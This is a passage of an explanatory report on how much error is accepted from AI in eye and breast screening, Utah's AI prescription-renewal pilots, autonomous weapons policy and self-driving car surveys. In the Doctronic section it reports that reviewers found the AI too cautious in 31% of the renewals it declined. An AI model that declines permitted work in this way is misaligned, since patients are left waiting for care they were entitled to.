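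The yearly examination is a weak safeguard, however, because fewer than half of people with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as recommended. Low attendance is also the strongest argument for the software. Suppose 100 people have the disease, half of them see a specialist, and the specialist detects 73% of cases. About 37 people would get a diagnosis. Software that tests all 100 at their regular doctor's office would flag about 87, though they would still need to see a specialist for treatment.

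The same software can pass or fail depending on how experts define the disease. The review *Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management of Diabetic Retinopathy* describes a Dutch study in which IDx-DR detected 91% of cases needing referral under one grading scheme and 68% under another. The lower figure would have fallen below the American minimum.

When the FDA authorised IDx-DR, it also wrote a rule for later products of the same type. The rule requires manufacturers to measure sensitivity and specificity and report confidence intervals, but it sets no minimum for either measure. According to Innolitics' *AEYE-DS*, a rival product had targets of 82% sensitivity and 87% specificity, which allowed more missed cases but fewer false alarms than IDx's published targets. For a 2022 update of IDx-DR, the FDA required performance equivalent to the previous version, according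 to Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3*, and did not directly compare the update with human performance.

### MASAI: AI and radiologists against two radiologists

Breast screening in Sweden sets a demanding human baseline for AI because two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial tested whether AI could replace most of the second readings without leaving more cancers undetected. According to ReachMD, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading and later excluded 19. That left 53,043 in the AI group and 52,872 in the double-reading group, as The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports.

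The software gave each examination a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also helped the radiologists find suspicious areas. Their reading workload fell by 44%, which implies that only about one examination in eight had two readers.

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a negative screening result and the next scheduled screening. This measure doesn't depend on a panel's opinion, and random assignment should spread the cancers that developed after the screening evenly between the groups.

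The researchers set a non-inferiority margin of 20%, so AI-supported screening would pass if they could rule out an interval cancer rate more than 20% higher than under double reading. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published the final analysis in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*. The table combines its main results, as summarised in epocrates' *AI-assisted mammography matches standard double reading in major screening trial* (2026), with detection rates from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert position paper.

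| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. AI-supported screening therefore met the trial's 20% margin, though it would have failed a 15% margin. In a programme screening a million women, a 20% margin would allow up to about 350 additional interval cancers. The trial's best estimate is about 210 fewer, but its data are compatible with up to about 320 more.

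AI-supported screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have come to light before the next screening. Finding them early helps if they would later have become dangerous, but otherwise it leads to unnecessary treatment. According to the position paper, a real benefit is more likely because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. The AI group also had fewer large or invasive interval cancers. Later screening rounds would provide stronger evidence, since early detection should reduce the number of advanced cancers found then.

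The researchers also checked safety before the trial ended. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, an analysis of the first 80,033 women found that radiologists recalled 2.2% of the AI group and 2.0% of the other group for further tests, with a false-positive rate of 1.5% in both. A large rise in recalls could have made the system unacceptable even if it missed fewer cancers.

MASAI measured the performance of this combination of software and radiologists, not of the software alone. It also tested version 1.7 of the software, which has since been updated. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared versions 1.7 and 2.1 on Norwegian mammograms. Version 1.7 gave the highest score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, and version 2.1 to 93.5%. The update would probably send more cancers to two radiologists, but a hospital using it would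 be relying partly on this comparison instead of the trial.

### The same accuracy in different patients

The number of mistakes a clinic should expect depends on sensitivity, specificity and prevalence, the share of its patients who have the disease. The table applies IDx-DR's rounded results, 87% sensitivity and 90% specificity, to 1,000 patients.

| Prevalence | Patients with the disease | Missed cases | False alarms | Positive results that are correct |
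|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 1.3 | 99 | 8% |
| 5% | 50 | 6.5 | 95 | 31% |
| 24% (as in the trial) | 240 | 31 | 76 | 73% |
| 50% | 500 | 65 | 50 | 90% |

At 1% prevalence, the clinic would refer about 108 people to find nine with the disease. At 50%, missed cases would outnumber false alarms. A regulator worried about overloading specialists might therefore want higher specificity for a test used on the general population, while a clinic for high-risk patients might care more about sensitivity.

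Breast screening needs very high specificity because few of the women screened have cancer. In the MASAI trial's AI group, about 8 women per 1,000 had a cancer found at or between screenings. A specificity of 90% would have produced about 99 false alarms per 1,000 women, compared with about 15 at the trial's 98.5%.

Trials can also make positive results look more reliable than they will be in practice. Abràmoff and colleagues recruited extra patients with poorly controlled blood sugar to find enough people with eye disease. Without them, prevalence would have been about 19% instead of 24%, and about 68% of positive results would have been correct instead of 73%. Sensitivity may also fall where disease is less common, because cases there are often milder and harder to detect.

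### How the AI's role changes the threshold

A missed case does less harm if someone else is likely to catch it. The acceptable miss rate for the software therefore depends on who looks at the patient or the image afterwards.

| Role | Example | If the software misses a case | Main cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra reader | ScreenTrustCAD breast screening study | Two radiologists may still find it | Time in a joint review |
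| Sorting cases by risk | MASAI | One radiologist still reads the image | A second reading |
| Choosing patients for another test | ScreenTrustMRI breast screening trial | The patient gets no additional scan | An unnecessary MRI scan |
| Deciding alone | IDx-DR | The disease may go unnoticed until the next examination | A visit to a specialist |

Suppose eight of 1,000 women have breast cancer, and the software misses one of the eight cancers. If the software acts as an extra reader, it adds no missed cancers, because two radiologists still read every image. If it sends that woman's image to a single radiologist who detects 70% of such cancers, the expected number missed is 0.3. If it decides alone, one cancer is missed. This calculation assumes that a low score doesn't make the radiologist less careful. A trial of the software alone could not test that assumption.

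An AI used as an extra reader mainly has to avoid wasting people's time. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that in ScreenTrustCAD, images with a high enough AI score went to a joint review even if neither radiologist had flagged them. The software could only add cases to the review, not remove them.

A shortage of staff or equipment can also determine the cut-off. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* reports that researchers in ScreenTrustMRI invited women for MRI if their mammograms looked normal but had AI scores in the top 6.9%. They wanted to limit MRI to selected women because it is expensive and qualified staff are scarce. A hospital with more scanners could choose a lower cut-off and find more cancers with the same software.

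### Renewing prescriptions in Utah

In January 2026 Utah announced a pilot in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions. According to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), the state agreed not to enforce its professional conduct laws against Doctronic if the company keeps to a contract. The system can renew about 190 common medicines for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a new medicine, change a treatment plan or renew controlled drugs.

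The contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), reduces human review in three phases:

1. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews every decision before the prescription goes to a pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, a doctor reviews every decision afterwards.
3. From then on, doctors review 5–10% of renewals each month.

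The contract lists agreement between the doctors and the AI as a benchmark but doesn't specify how often they must agree. The state can cancel the pilot at any time, so in practice officials decide case by case whether the system is good enough.

Utah did set minimum agreement rates for its next pilot, in which the company Legion Health uses AI to renew psychiatric prescriptions. Doctors must agree with the AI in more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. The state's AI office could not impose these terms alone because, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions* page, it needs the cooperation of the agency that regulates the industry, in this case the professional licensing division.

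Doctronic's early results would have failed Legion's test. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. If that doctor wanted more information, a second one reviewed the case, and at least one of the two considered the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. Reviewers thought the AI was too cautious in 31% of the cases where it declined to renew and passed the request to a doctor.

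At these rates, the AI would recommend renewal for about 720 of every 1,000 requests. The first doctor would question about 65 of those recommendations, and neither doctor would approve about 22 of them on the information available. The AI would also pass on about 87 requests that it could have approved. The 97% figure favors the AI because nobody sought a second opinion when the first doctor agreed, so a second opinion could only turn a disagreement into an agreement.

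Doctors also disagree with each other. The state's AI office told the medical licensing board, in slides titled *Healthcare AI*, that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with one another. If two doctors agree only 91% of the time, most doctors would also fail a 98% requirement. Legion's shorter list of medicines may make agreement easier, but its threshold could still be higher than the rate at which doctors agree with each other.

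Agreement is also an imperfect measure of safety. A doctor and an AI can make the same mistake, and a disagreement may be harmless. Doctronic's own doctors did the early reviews, although the state has since begun an independent evaluation. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said in a status report, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that it knew of no serious safety incidents but did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. The company had rated the disagreements reported by then as minor-to-moderate risk at most.

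The pilot also does not measure how often doctors make mistakes when renewing prescriptions in ordinary practice. Doctronic notes in its proposal that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. A careful reviewer may therefore be a stricter comparison than the routine service the AI would replace.

The first 1,250 patients are too few to rule out rare but serious errors. By the rule of three, even if no serious errors were found, the true rate could be as high as about one patient in 400. Once doctors review only 5–10% of renewals, they will miss most individual mistakes, though monthly sampling could still reveal a common problem. The review rules may change. The contract requires doctors to check all of the next 1,000 patients' renewals, but Fierce Healthcare describes a plan to sample only 10% of cases in that phase.

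Eleven of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot in April 2026. Officials refused because a doctor was still approving every renewal, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). In June the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued oversight by doctors. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported that the FDA could potentially intervene but had signalled that it did not plan to.

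In October 2026 Utah approved three more pilots, covering acne treatment, prescription refills and care plans for pelvic floor therapy. Vaidya (2026), in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*, reports that these systems could eventually work without human review. The acne system, from Nolla Health, can write a patient's first prescription, with doctors initially reviewing its work in three stages (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). This is harder than renewing a prescription, because no doctor has already diagnosed the condition and chosen the medicine.

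### General chatbots

Doctronic also runs a free chatbot that gives health information. The company reported more than 14 million chats in its proposal to Utah, but the contract covers only prescription renewals. The pilot therefore requires doctors to review the system's decision to renew a blood pressure medicine, but not the chatbot's answer to someone who asks whether a headache is dangerous.

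The FDA makes a similar distinction based on a product's intended use. Software sold to diagnose eye disease is a medical device, but a general chatbot offered as a source of information usually isn't, even if many people use it to interpret their symptoms. In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on software that supports medical decisions, and its commissioner, Marty Makary, said that products that simply provide information could do so without FDA regulation. The guidance sets no maximum error rate for chatbots. A California law that took effect the same month bars AI products from implying that their advice comes from a licensed health professional, but it doesn't set a minimum accuracy for the advice.

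In practice, the company that makes a general chatbot decides when it is accurate enough to release. A regulator that wanted to set error limits would need one for emergencies the chatbot misses and another for people it sends to hospital unnecessarily. The regulator would also need to know what happened to people after the conversation, which the company usually cannot see.

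## Weapons: human judgement in place of a number

Medical trials set an acceptable error rate for each product, but rules on autonomous weapons rarely set one for attacks on the wrong target. They require people to exercise judgement over the use of force and leave officials to decide whether each weapon is reliable enough. Weapons rules do set numerical limits on mechanical failures, such as mines that stay live too long.

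### How the law judges an attack

The law of war places three main duties on people who plan or order an attack. Distinction requires them to attack only fighters and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if they expect the harm to civilians to be excessive compared with the military advantage. Precaution requires them to do everything feasible to verify the target and to limit civilian harm.

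These duties apply to each attack separately, and courts consider what the commander knew at the time. A commander who bombs a house after careful checks may have acted lawfully even if the people inside turn out to be civilians, and one who makes no checks may have broken the law even if they turn out to be soldiers. A low average error rate therefore cannot make a particular attack lawful. A high one still matters, because a commander who knew that a system picked the wrong target one time in five could hardly claim to have taken reasonable precautions after using it near civilians.

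Armies sometimes attack a real military target knowing that civilians nearby will probably die, and those deaths are not targeting errors. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American commanders needed the defense secretary's approval for any strike they expected to kill more than 30 civilians. That number determined who had to approve a strike, not how often strikes could hit the wrong place.

### Human mistakes that few armies count

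A parity standard for weapons would need a human baseline, but armies seldom publish one. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes a mistake from the war in Afghanistan. In 2009 Ramos was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers whose radio intercepts, snipers and machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was closing in. Ramos gave permission to fire, and two Rangers were wounded. Calculating an error rate would require counting both such mistakes and all decisions about whether to shoot.

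Armies count deaths among their own troops most carefully. Friendly fire killed 35 of the 148 Americans who died in action in the 1991 Gulf War, or 24%. But this share doesn't measure how often soldiers misidentified a target.

Records of civilian deaths are much less reliable. In *The Uncounted* (2017), the journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal investigated 103 air strikes in northern Iraq by the American-led coalition and found that one in five had killed civilians, while the coalition's figures implied one in 157. The areas they visited may not have been typical, and the coalition may have expected some of the deaths when it attacked real targets. A regulator who used the official figure as the human baseline would hold machines to a standard about 31 times stricter than one who used the journalists' figure.

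### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American policy is Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012. Its current requirements are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), though in June 2026 President Trump ordered the department to rewrite the directive within 90 days. The directive covers autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human intervention once activated, and semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that a person has selected.

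Both kinds must leave commanders room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. A person does not have to approve every shot. A commander might exercise judgement by choosing the area, time limit and type of target before activating the weapon. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the revised directive for keeping this ambiguous wording. The vagueness has some practical value, since a system that shoots down incoming missiles may have seconds to act, while a drone searching for a person may have hours. But it also gives outsiders no clear way to show that a weapon does not meet the requirement.

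The testing duties are more specific. Developers must test weapons in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and retest them after software changes. A weapon must stop or ask for further instructions if it cannot complete an attack within the intended time and area. Before a weapon enters service, its developers must show that they can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

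The directive requires developers to minimise the probability and consequences of failures, and its definition of failure includes human error, jamming, decoys and unexpected situations. Minimising failures here means reducing unintended attacks "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and developers need not reach the lowest possible risk by building a weapon that never fires. The directive doesn't set an acceptable level, but it makes a senior official responsible for overseeing "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability", so the department could set a number for a particular weapon without publishing it.

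Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service. The deputy defense secretary can waive this review in cases of urgent military need. Systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden attacks are exempt from the review if an operator supervises them and they attack only objects such as missiles, but they still need testing.

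Other governments also rely on judgement. An article on the Australian Army's website The Cove quotes British policy as requiring "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's principles as requiring "appropriate levels of judgment and care".

The Pentagon's revision of its autonomous weapons policy could loosen or tighten these requirements. Senator Ruben Gallego warned the defence secretary that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian harm, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). A Senate defence bill would write the human judgement requirement into law, again without defining it. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the bill would also require the Pentagon to tell Congress about incidents involving autonomous weapons. To calculate an error rate from those reports, Congress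 would also need to know the number of attacks.

### Numbers for mines, submunitions and nuclear accidents

Governments have been willing to set limits for weapons that fail mechanically.

| Failure | Maximum | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered anti-personnel mine does not self-destruct within 30 days | 10% | Amended Protocol II (1996) |
| The same mine still works as a mine after 120 days | 1 in 1,000 | Amended Protocol II (1996) |
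| Submunition is left unexploded | 1% | US policy of 2008, for use after 2018 |
| Nuclear weapon detonates by accident in normal conditions | 1 in a billion per weapon lifetime | US criteria of 1968 |
| Nuclear weapon detonates in an accident such as a fire or crash | 1 in a million per accident | US criteria of 1968 |

Amended Protocol II is part of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and incendiary bombs. The limits in the table apply to mines that aircraft or artillery scatter from a distance. If an army scattered 10,000 of them, the limits would allow up to 1,000 to fail to destroy themselves within 30 days, but no more than 10 to still work after 120 days. The backup that disables mines that did not destroy themselves can therefore fail on only one in 100 of them.

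Submunitions are the small bomblets inside a cluster munition, and those that fail to explode can kill civilians years later. In 2008 the US defense secretary, Robert Gates, ordered the military to stop using cluster munitions after 2018 if more than 1% of their submunitions failed to explode. One widely stocked American rocket carried 644 submunitions, so it would leave about six unexploded at a 1% failure rate and about 64 at 10%.

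The Pentagon abandoned that deadline in November 2017. It considered the weapons militarily necessary, so it let commanders use older munitions until it had enough better ones to replace them. In 2023 the United States sent Ukraine cluster shells that it said had a failure rate of no more than 2.35%, more than double the 2008 limit. The number made the safety standard clear, but the government could still drop it when meeting it would have meant giving up a weapon.

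The nuclear limits are far stricter because a single failure could be catastrophic. Engineers cannot test enough weapons to demonstrate such low probabilities, a problem they also face with the aviation limit of one in a billion. They rely instead on design features such as switches that close only after receiving a particular signal, and essential parts that stop working in a fire before the switches can fail.

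### Why a wrong target is harder to specify

A tester can fire 10,000 submunitions on a test range and count how many fail to explode, though the result depends on conditions such as soft ground. The US Congressional Research Service has reported that some manufacturers claim failure rates of 2–5%, while people who clear battlefields often find 10–30%. But both groups agree on what an unexploded submunition is and can find it on the ground.

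A wrong target is harder to recognise. A soldier who surrenders is no longer a lawful target, and a civilian who joins the fighting can become one. After a strike, investigators may be unable to reach the site or identify the dead. The army may then record an adult man as a fighter because nobody has shown otherwise, which lowers its apparent error rate.

As with medical tests, the share of flagged people who are flagged wrongly also depends on how rare the real targets are. Suppose software flags 90% of fighters and 1% of civilians. In a group of 10,000 people that includes 5,000 fighters, it would flag 4,500 fighters and 50 civilians. In a town of 10,000 with only 100 fighters, it would flag 90 fighters and 99 civilians, so more than half of the people it flagged would be civilians.

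Enemies also try to cause errors. If an army published the conditions under which its software mistook a bus for a military truck, the other side could make its trucks look like buses. Publishing test results doesn't change the conditions that can make a submunition's fuse fail, such as mud.

Despite these difficulties, a government could still set a numerical limit. It could require that a weapon that attacks tanks mistake no more than one bus in 10,000 for a tank under listed conditions of light, distance and camouflage. Tests could reveal a bad system even if they could not guarantee safety in battle. A limit would be easier to justify at sea or high in the air, where Ramos thinks autonomous weapons may work, than in a crowded street. The lack of limits may be partly political, since civilians could see from a published limit how many mistaken attacks a government was prepared to accept.

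### Patriot: people who trusted the machine

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March a battery shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members. On 2 April another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot.

The British inquiry into the Tornado found several causes. The Patriot system classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radar. Its criteria for such missiles covered many types from around the world, and the inquiry thought they should have been narrower and based on the threat from Iraq. The Tornado's equipment for identifying itself as friendly was not working, and the battery lacked its full communications equipment. The crew had about a minute to decide, and their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the system would probably have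 reclassified the aircraft.

An American review by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, also criticised the reliance on automation and called for operators to be more involved. It counted about 41,000 coalition aircraft sorties and nine Iraqi ballistic missile attacks, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for each missile attack. If the system had mistaken one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms in addition to the nine real ones. A setting that makes sense under heavy missile attack can therefore be dangerous when nearly everything in the sky is friendly.

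A person had authorised the shot at the Tornado, so requiring human approval would not have prevented it. The crew needed time and independent information to challenge the classification. Under the 2023 directive, a supervised system defending a base against missiles would normally be exempt from senior review.

### Lavender: a reported 10% error rate

In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* that Israel's army had used a system called Lavender to identify suspected militants in Gaza. He cited six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people, and that the army approved its widespread use after staff checked a sample of several hundred and found the system about 90% accurate. Some officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to check that the target was male.

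The army denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone was a militant. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. The 10% figure and the claim that the army accepted it therefore remain allegations by unnamed sources.

If the account is right, 10% of the people marked were not militants, which could mean about 3,700 people on a list of 37,000. Finding 10% in a sample of 300 names, for example, would be consistent with a true rate of roughly 7% to 14%. The check would also have counted a marking as correct if it matched the army's other intelligence, which could itself be wrong. The account gives no comparable error rate for human analysts, so there is no way to tell from it whether Lavender was better or worse than the people whose work it took over.

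### Minab: a strike under investigation

On 28 February 2026, at the start of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a strike hit a school in the city of Minab and killed about 120 children. The American military was using Maven, a Palantir targeting system that helped it strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) described press reports in which US officials blamed the school strike on outdated intelligence, unheeded warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

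Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (The Next Web, June 2026) reported that Dario Amodei did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike, and that he said a human makes the final decision.

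If outdated intelligence was the main cause, an ordinary accuracy test might not have revealed the problem. Software could correctly match a building to an old record that wrongly listed it as military, and the missile could then hit the building the commander chose. A useful error rate would have to cover the whole process, including the age of the records and the time people had to check them. Speed matters too, because at 1,000 strikes a day, an error rate of 1% would mean ten wrong targets a day.

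Witnesses warned Congress in September that human approval may not ensure control when AI leaves people less time to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Directive 3000.09 does not apply to systems that aren't weapons, so its coverage of targeting software is uncertain. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should include software that selects targets and directs other weapons. That change would still leave out software that only recommends targets to a person, as the army's critics say Lavender did.

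### Could machines make fewer mistakes than soldiers?

The roboticist Ronald Arkin argued in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009) that machines could eventually follow the law of war better than people do. A robot does not have to protect its own life, so it can wait for a suspected fighter to shoot first. It does not feel fear or want revenge, and it could combine information from many sensors faster than a soldier. Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", a component that would block any attack that broke programmed rules.

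Arkin pointed to evidence that soldiers' conduct could improve. In a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, about 10% of soldiers and marines reported mistreating civilians, for example by hitting them or damaging their property unnecessarily. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that troops should treat civilians with dignity and respect. Arkin therefore proposed that robots be required to match human soldiers, and has supported a moratorium until they can.

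The survey is better evidence about deliberate mistreatment than about mistaken identity. Removing anger might prevent a revenge killing without helping a machine tell a farmer from a fighter. The computer scientist Noel Sharkey has objected that nobody can give a robot a precise definition of a civilian, and that proportionality requires judgements software cannot make. Ramos similarly argues that soldiers in close combat infer intentions from context, while AI compares sensor data with learned patterns. For example, a soldier may need context to tell whether a child crouching by a road is playing, hurt or planting a bomb.

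This objection is persuasive for crowded streets, but it doesn't show that people make these judgements accurately. Ramos's platoon had experienced soldiers and several sources of information, but still fired at the wrong place. Ramos thinks an AI system that flagged contradictions might have helped. Arkin's comparison between a robot and an unaided soldier may therefore favour the robot. A soldier with the same sensors and a good warning system might do better than either the robot or the unaided soldier, though the Patriot crew's experience suggests that people can also become worse at questioning a machine.

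Wrongful deaths could rise even if the error rate per attack fell. If machines halved the rate of mistaken attacks but led armed forces to attack three times as often, the number of mistakes would rise by 50%. Copies of the same software could also repeat one error across a whole front before anyone noticed. Other critics would reject the machines even if they made fewer mistakes, because they believe a person should take responsibility for a decision to kill.

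### Public opposition and accuracy

Simple polls find considerable opposition to autonomous weapons. In a 2013 survey of 1,000 Americans by the political scientist Charli Carpenter, 55% opposed them and 26% supported them. An Ipsos poll of 26 countries in 2018, commissioned by campaigners for a ban, found 61% opposed and 22% in favour. Opponents could give more than one reason, and 66% said the weapons would cross a moral line, while 54% said they would be unaccountable.

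Michael Horowitz suspected that these answers depended on how the question was framed. In *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016), he ran two experiments in which different groups of Americans read different descriptions of the weapons. Support for developing them was higher among people who read that other countries or armed groups were doing so. People were also much more willing to use them if this would protect American troops.

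*Algorithmic Aversion?* (2024), by Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka, tested three possible reasons for opposition to these weapons by varying what Americans read about the risk of errors, responsibility for bad outcomes and human dignity. Beliefs about whether the weapons made more mistakes than human-operated ones significantly affected support, but there was limited evidence that concerns about dignity did. This is hard to reconcile with the Ipsos poll, in which most opponents gave a moral reason. People may cite a principle when asked why they object, but still change their minds when they learn that a weapon is more accurate.

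### The Geneva decision

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for 13 years under the same convention that limits scattered mines. On 21 November 2026 they agreed to start developing international rules. Experts have two years to draft a text, and governments left open whether it will be legally binding (*U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*, The Science Diplomat, November 2026). The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia also resisted binding rules. *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (JURIST, 2026) attributes the lack of a treaty mandate to the two countries' opposition.

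By 2025, the experts' working text called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", along with measures such as limits on where and how long a weapon may operate. It set no maximum rate of misidentification. The American wording, "appropriate levels of human judgment", has been influential, and CNAS (2023), a Washington research institute, describes it as a centrepiece of the US position in the UN talks.

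The proposal closest to a reliability requirement is a ban on weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has supported such a ban since 2021, along with a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. During the November conference, the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026) urged governments to preserve meaningful human control. A ban on unpredictable weapons could exclude a system that nobody had tested properly. But a weapon that consistently chose the wrong target 5% of the time would be predictable, so negotiators would need a separate rule to decide whether 5% was too high.

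## How much machine error people say they would accept

Researchers who survey people about autonomous weapons mostly ask whether they support such weapons. Researchers studying driving, medicine and credit scoring have asked more precise questions, which let them estimate the error rate people say they would accept (stated tolerance).

### Where "four to five times as safe" comes from

Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, surveyed 499 people in China, whom interviewers approached in places such as parks, bus stations and shopping malls. The researchers randomly assigned 239 people to judge the risks of human-driven cars and 260 to judge those of self-driving cars. Respondents rated annual risks of death, ranging from one in 1,000 to one in 10 million, as impossible, hard or easy to accept, or fully acceptable. They did not have to say how much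 safer a self-driving car should be than a human-driven one.

The researchers counted the last two answers as acceptance and compared the share of people who accepted each risk with the size of the risk. The results lay close to a curve of the form

*A* = *a* − *b* × ln(*r*)

where *A* is the share of people who accept a yearly risk of death *r*. Liu, Wang and Vincent (2020), in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, give *a* as −0.535 and *b* as 0.079 for human drivers in China, and −0.539 and 0.072 for self-driving cars. At one death per million people a year, about 56% would accept the risk from human drivers and 46% would accept it from self-driving cars.

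To turn this ten-point gap into a safety factor, the researchers compared the levels of risk that the same share of respondents would accept from human driving and from self-driving cars. Half would accept 2.1 deaths per million people from human driving but only 0.5 from self-driving cars, a ratio of just over four. The ratio is so large because acceptance rises slowly as risk falls. Cutting the risk from self-driving cars tenfold raises acceptance by only about 17 points, so raising it by ten points takes a fourfold cut.

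The table gives the acceptable yearly deaths per million people at different levels of support, including results from a later survey in South Korea.

| Share accepting the risk | China, human drivers | China, self-driving | Ratio | South Korea, human drivers | South Korea, self-driving | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 27 | 8.1 | 3.3 | 53 | 18 | 3.0 |
| 50% | 2.1 | 0.5 | 4.3 | 10 | 2.2 | 4.6 |
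| 70% | 0.17 | 0.03 | 5.6 | 2.0 | 0.28 | 7.0 |
| 80% | 0.048 | 0.0075 | 6.4 | 0.86 | 0.098 | 8.7 |

"Four to five times as safe" therefore describes the middle of the range. For 80% of people to accept self-driving cars, the cars would have to be six to nine times as safe. The Chinese figures at that level are extrapolations, and the smallest risk in the questionnaire was 0.1 deaths per million.

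The absolute numbers are hard to take literally. China had about 188 road deaths per million people a year, and the curve implies that only about 14% of respondents would accept that risk from human drivers. Half of the respondents would accept only about a ninetieth of that risk, yet people in China kept using the roads. The ratio is more credible because the two groups answered the same questions, so a general tendency to give strict answers would affect both.

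### A car five times as safe

In the South Korean survey, 549 people answered the same questions. Averaged over several levels of support, the ratio for deaths was 5.5 in South Korea and 4.7 in China. The ratio for injuries was lower, at 4.0 and 2.4.

Liu and colleagues then ran experiments in which people imagined taking a taxi and rated how acceptable the risk was from 1 to 10. Among 292 Chinese students, the average rating was 5.4 for a human driver of average safety and 4.7 for an equally safe self-driving car. Among 273 South Korean students, the averages were 4.6 and 4.0. In both groups, lower trust in the self-driving car statistically accounted for the difference, while greater fear did not. Fear did help explain why the South Koreans were less willing to ride in the self-driving car.

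In a later experiment, 120 young South Koreans rated a self-driving taxi described as five times as safe as the average driver. They found its risk as acceptable as the earlier group had found the human driver's (both ratings were 4.6), though they still felt more fear. The researchers took this as support for the factor of four to five. But they did not test a taxi that was two or three times as safe, which might also have matched the human driver's rating. They also compared the new group with people from an earlier experiment instead of randomly assigning everyone at the same time.

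### Drivers who think they are better than average

Most drivers believe they drive better than average. In *Safer than the average human driver (who is less safe than me)?*, Nees (2019) argued that a car that merely beats the average may therefore not seem safe enough to them. Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, tested this idea on three large samples of Americans.

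In the first study, 1,745 people said how much safer than the average human driver a ride-sharing car would have to be before they would ride in it. Half considered a self-driving car and half a car with a human driver. Only 11% would ride in a self-driving car that had 10% fewer accidents than average. Respondents also estimated what share of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did, and the median answer was 66%. People who rated their own driving more highly wanted the car to be safer.

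Suppose average drivers have 100 crashes over some distance, and a self-driving car that is 20% safer has 80. Someone who believes they are in the safest tenth of drivers might expect to have only 50, so they would see the car as 60% more dangerous than their own driving. If they are really an average driver, the car would cut their risk by 20%. The median respondent, who claimed the equivalent of 34 crashes, would see the car as more than twice as dangerous.

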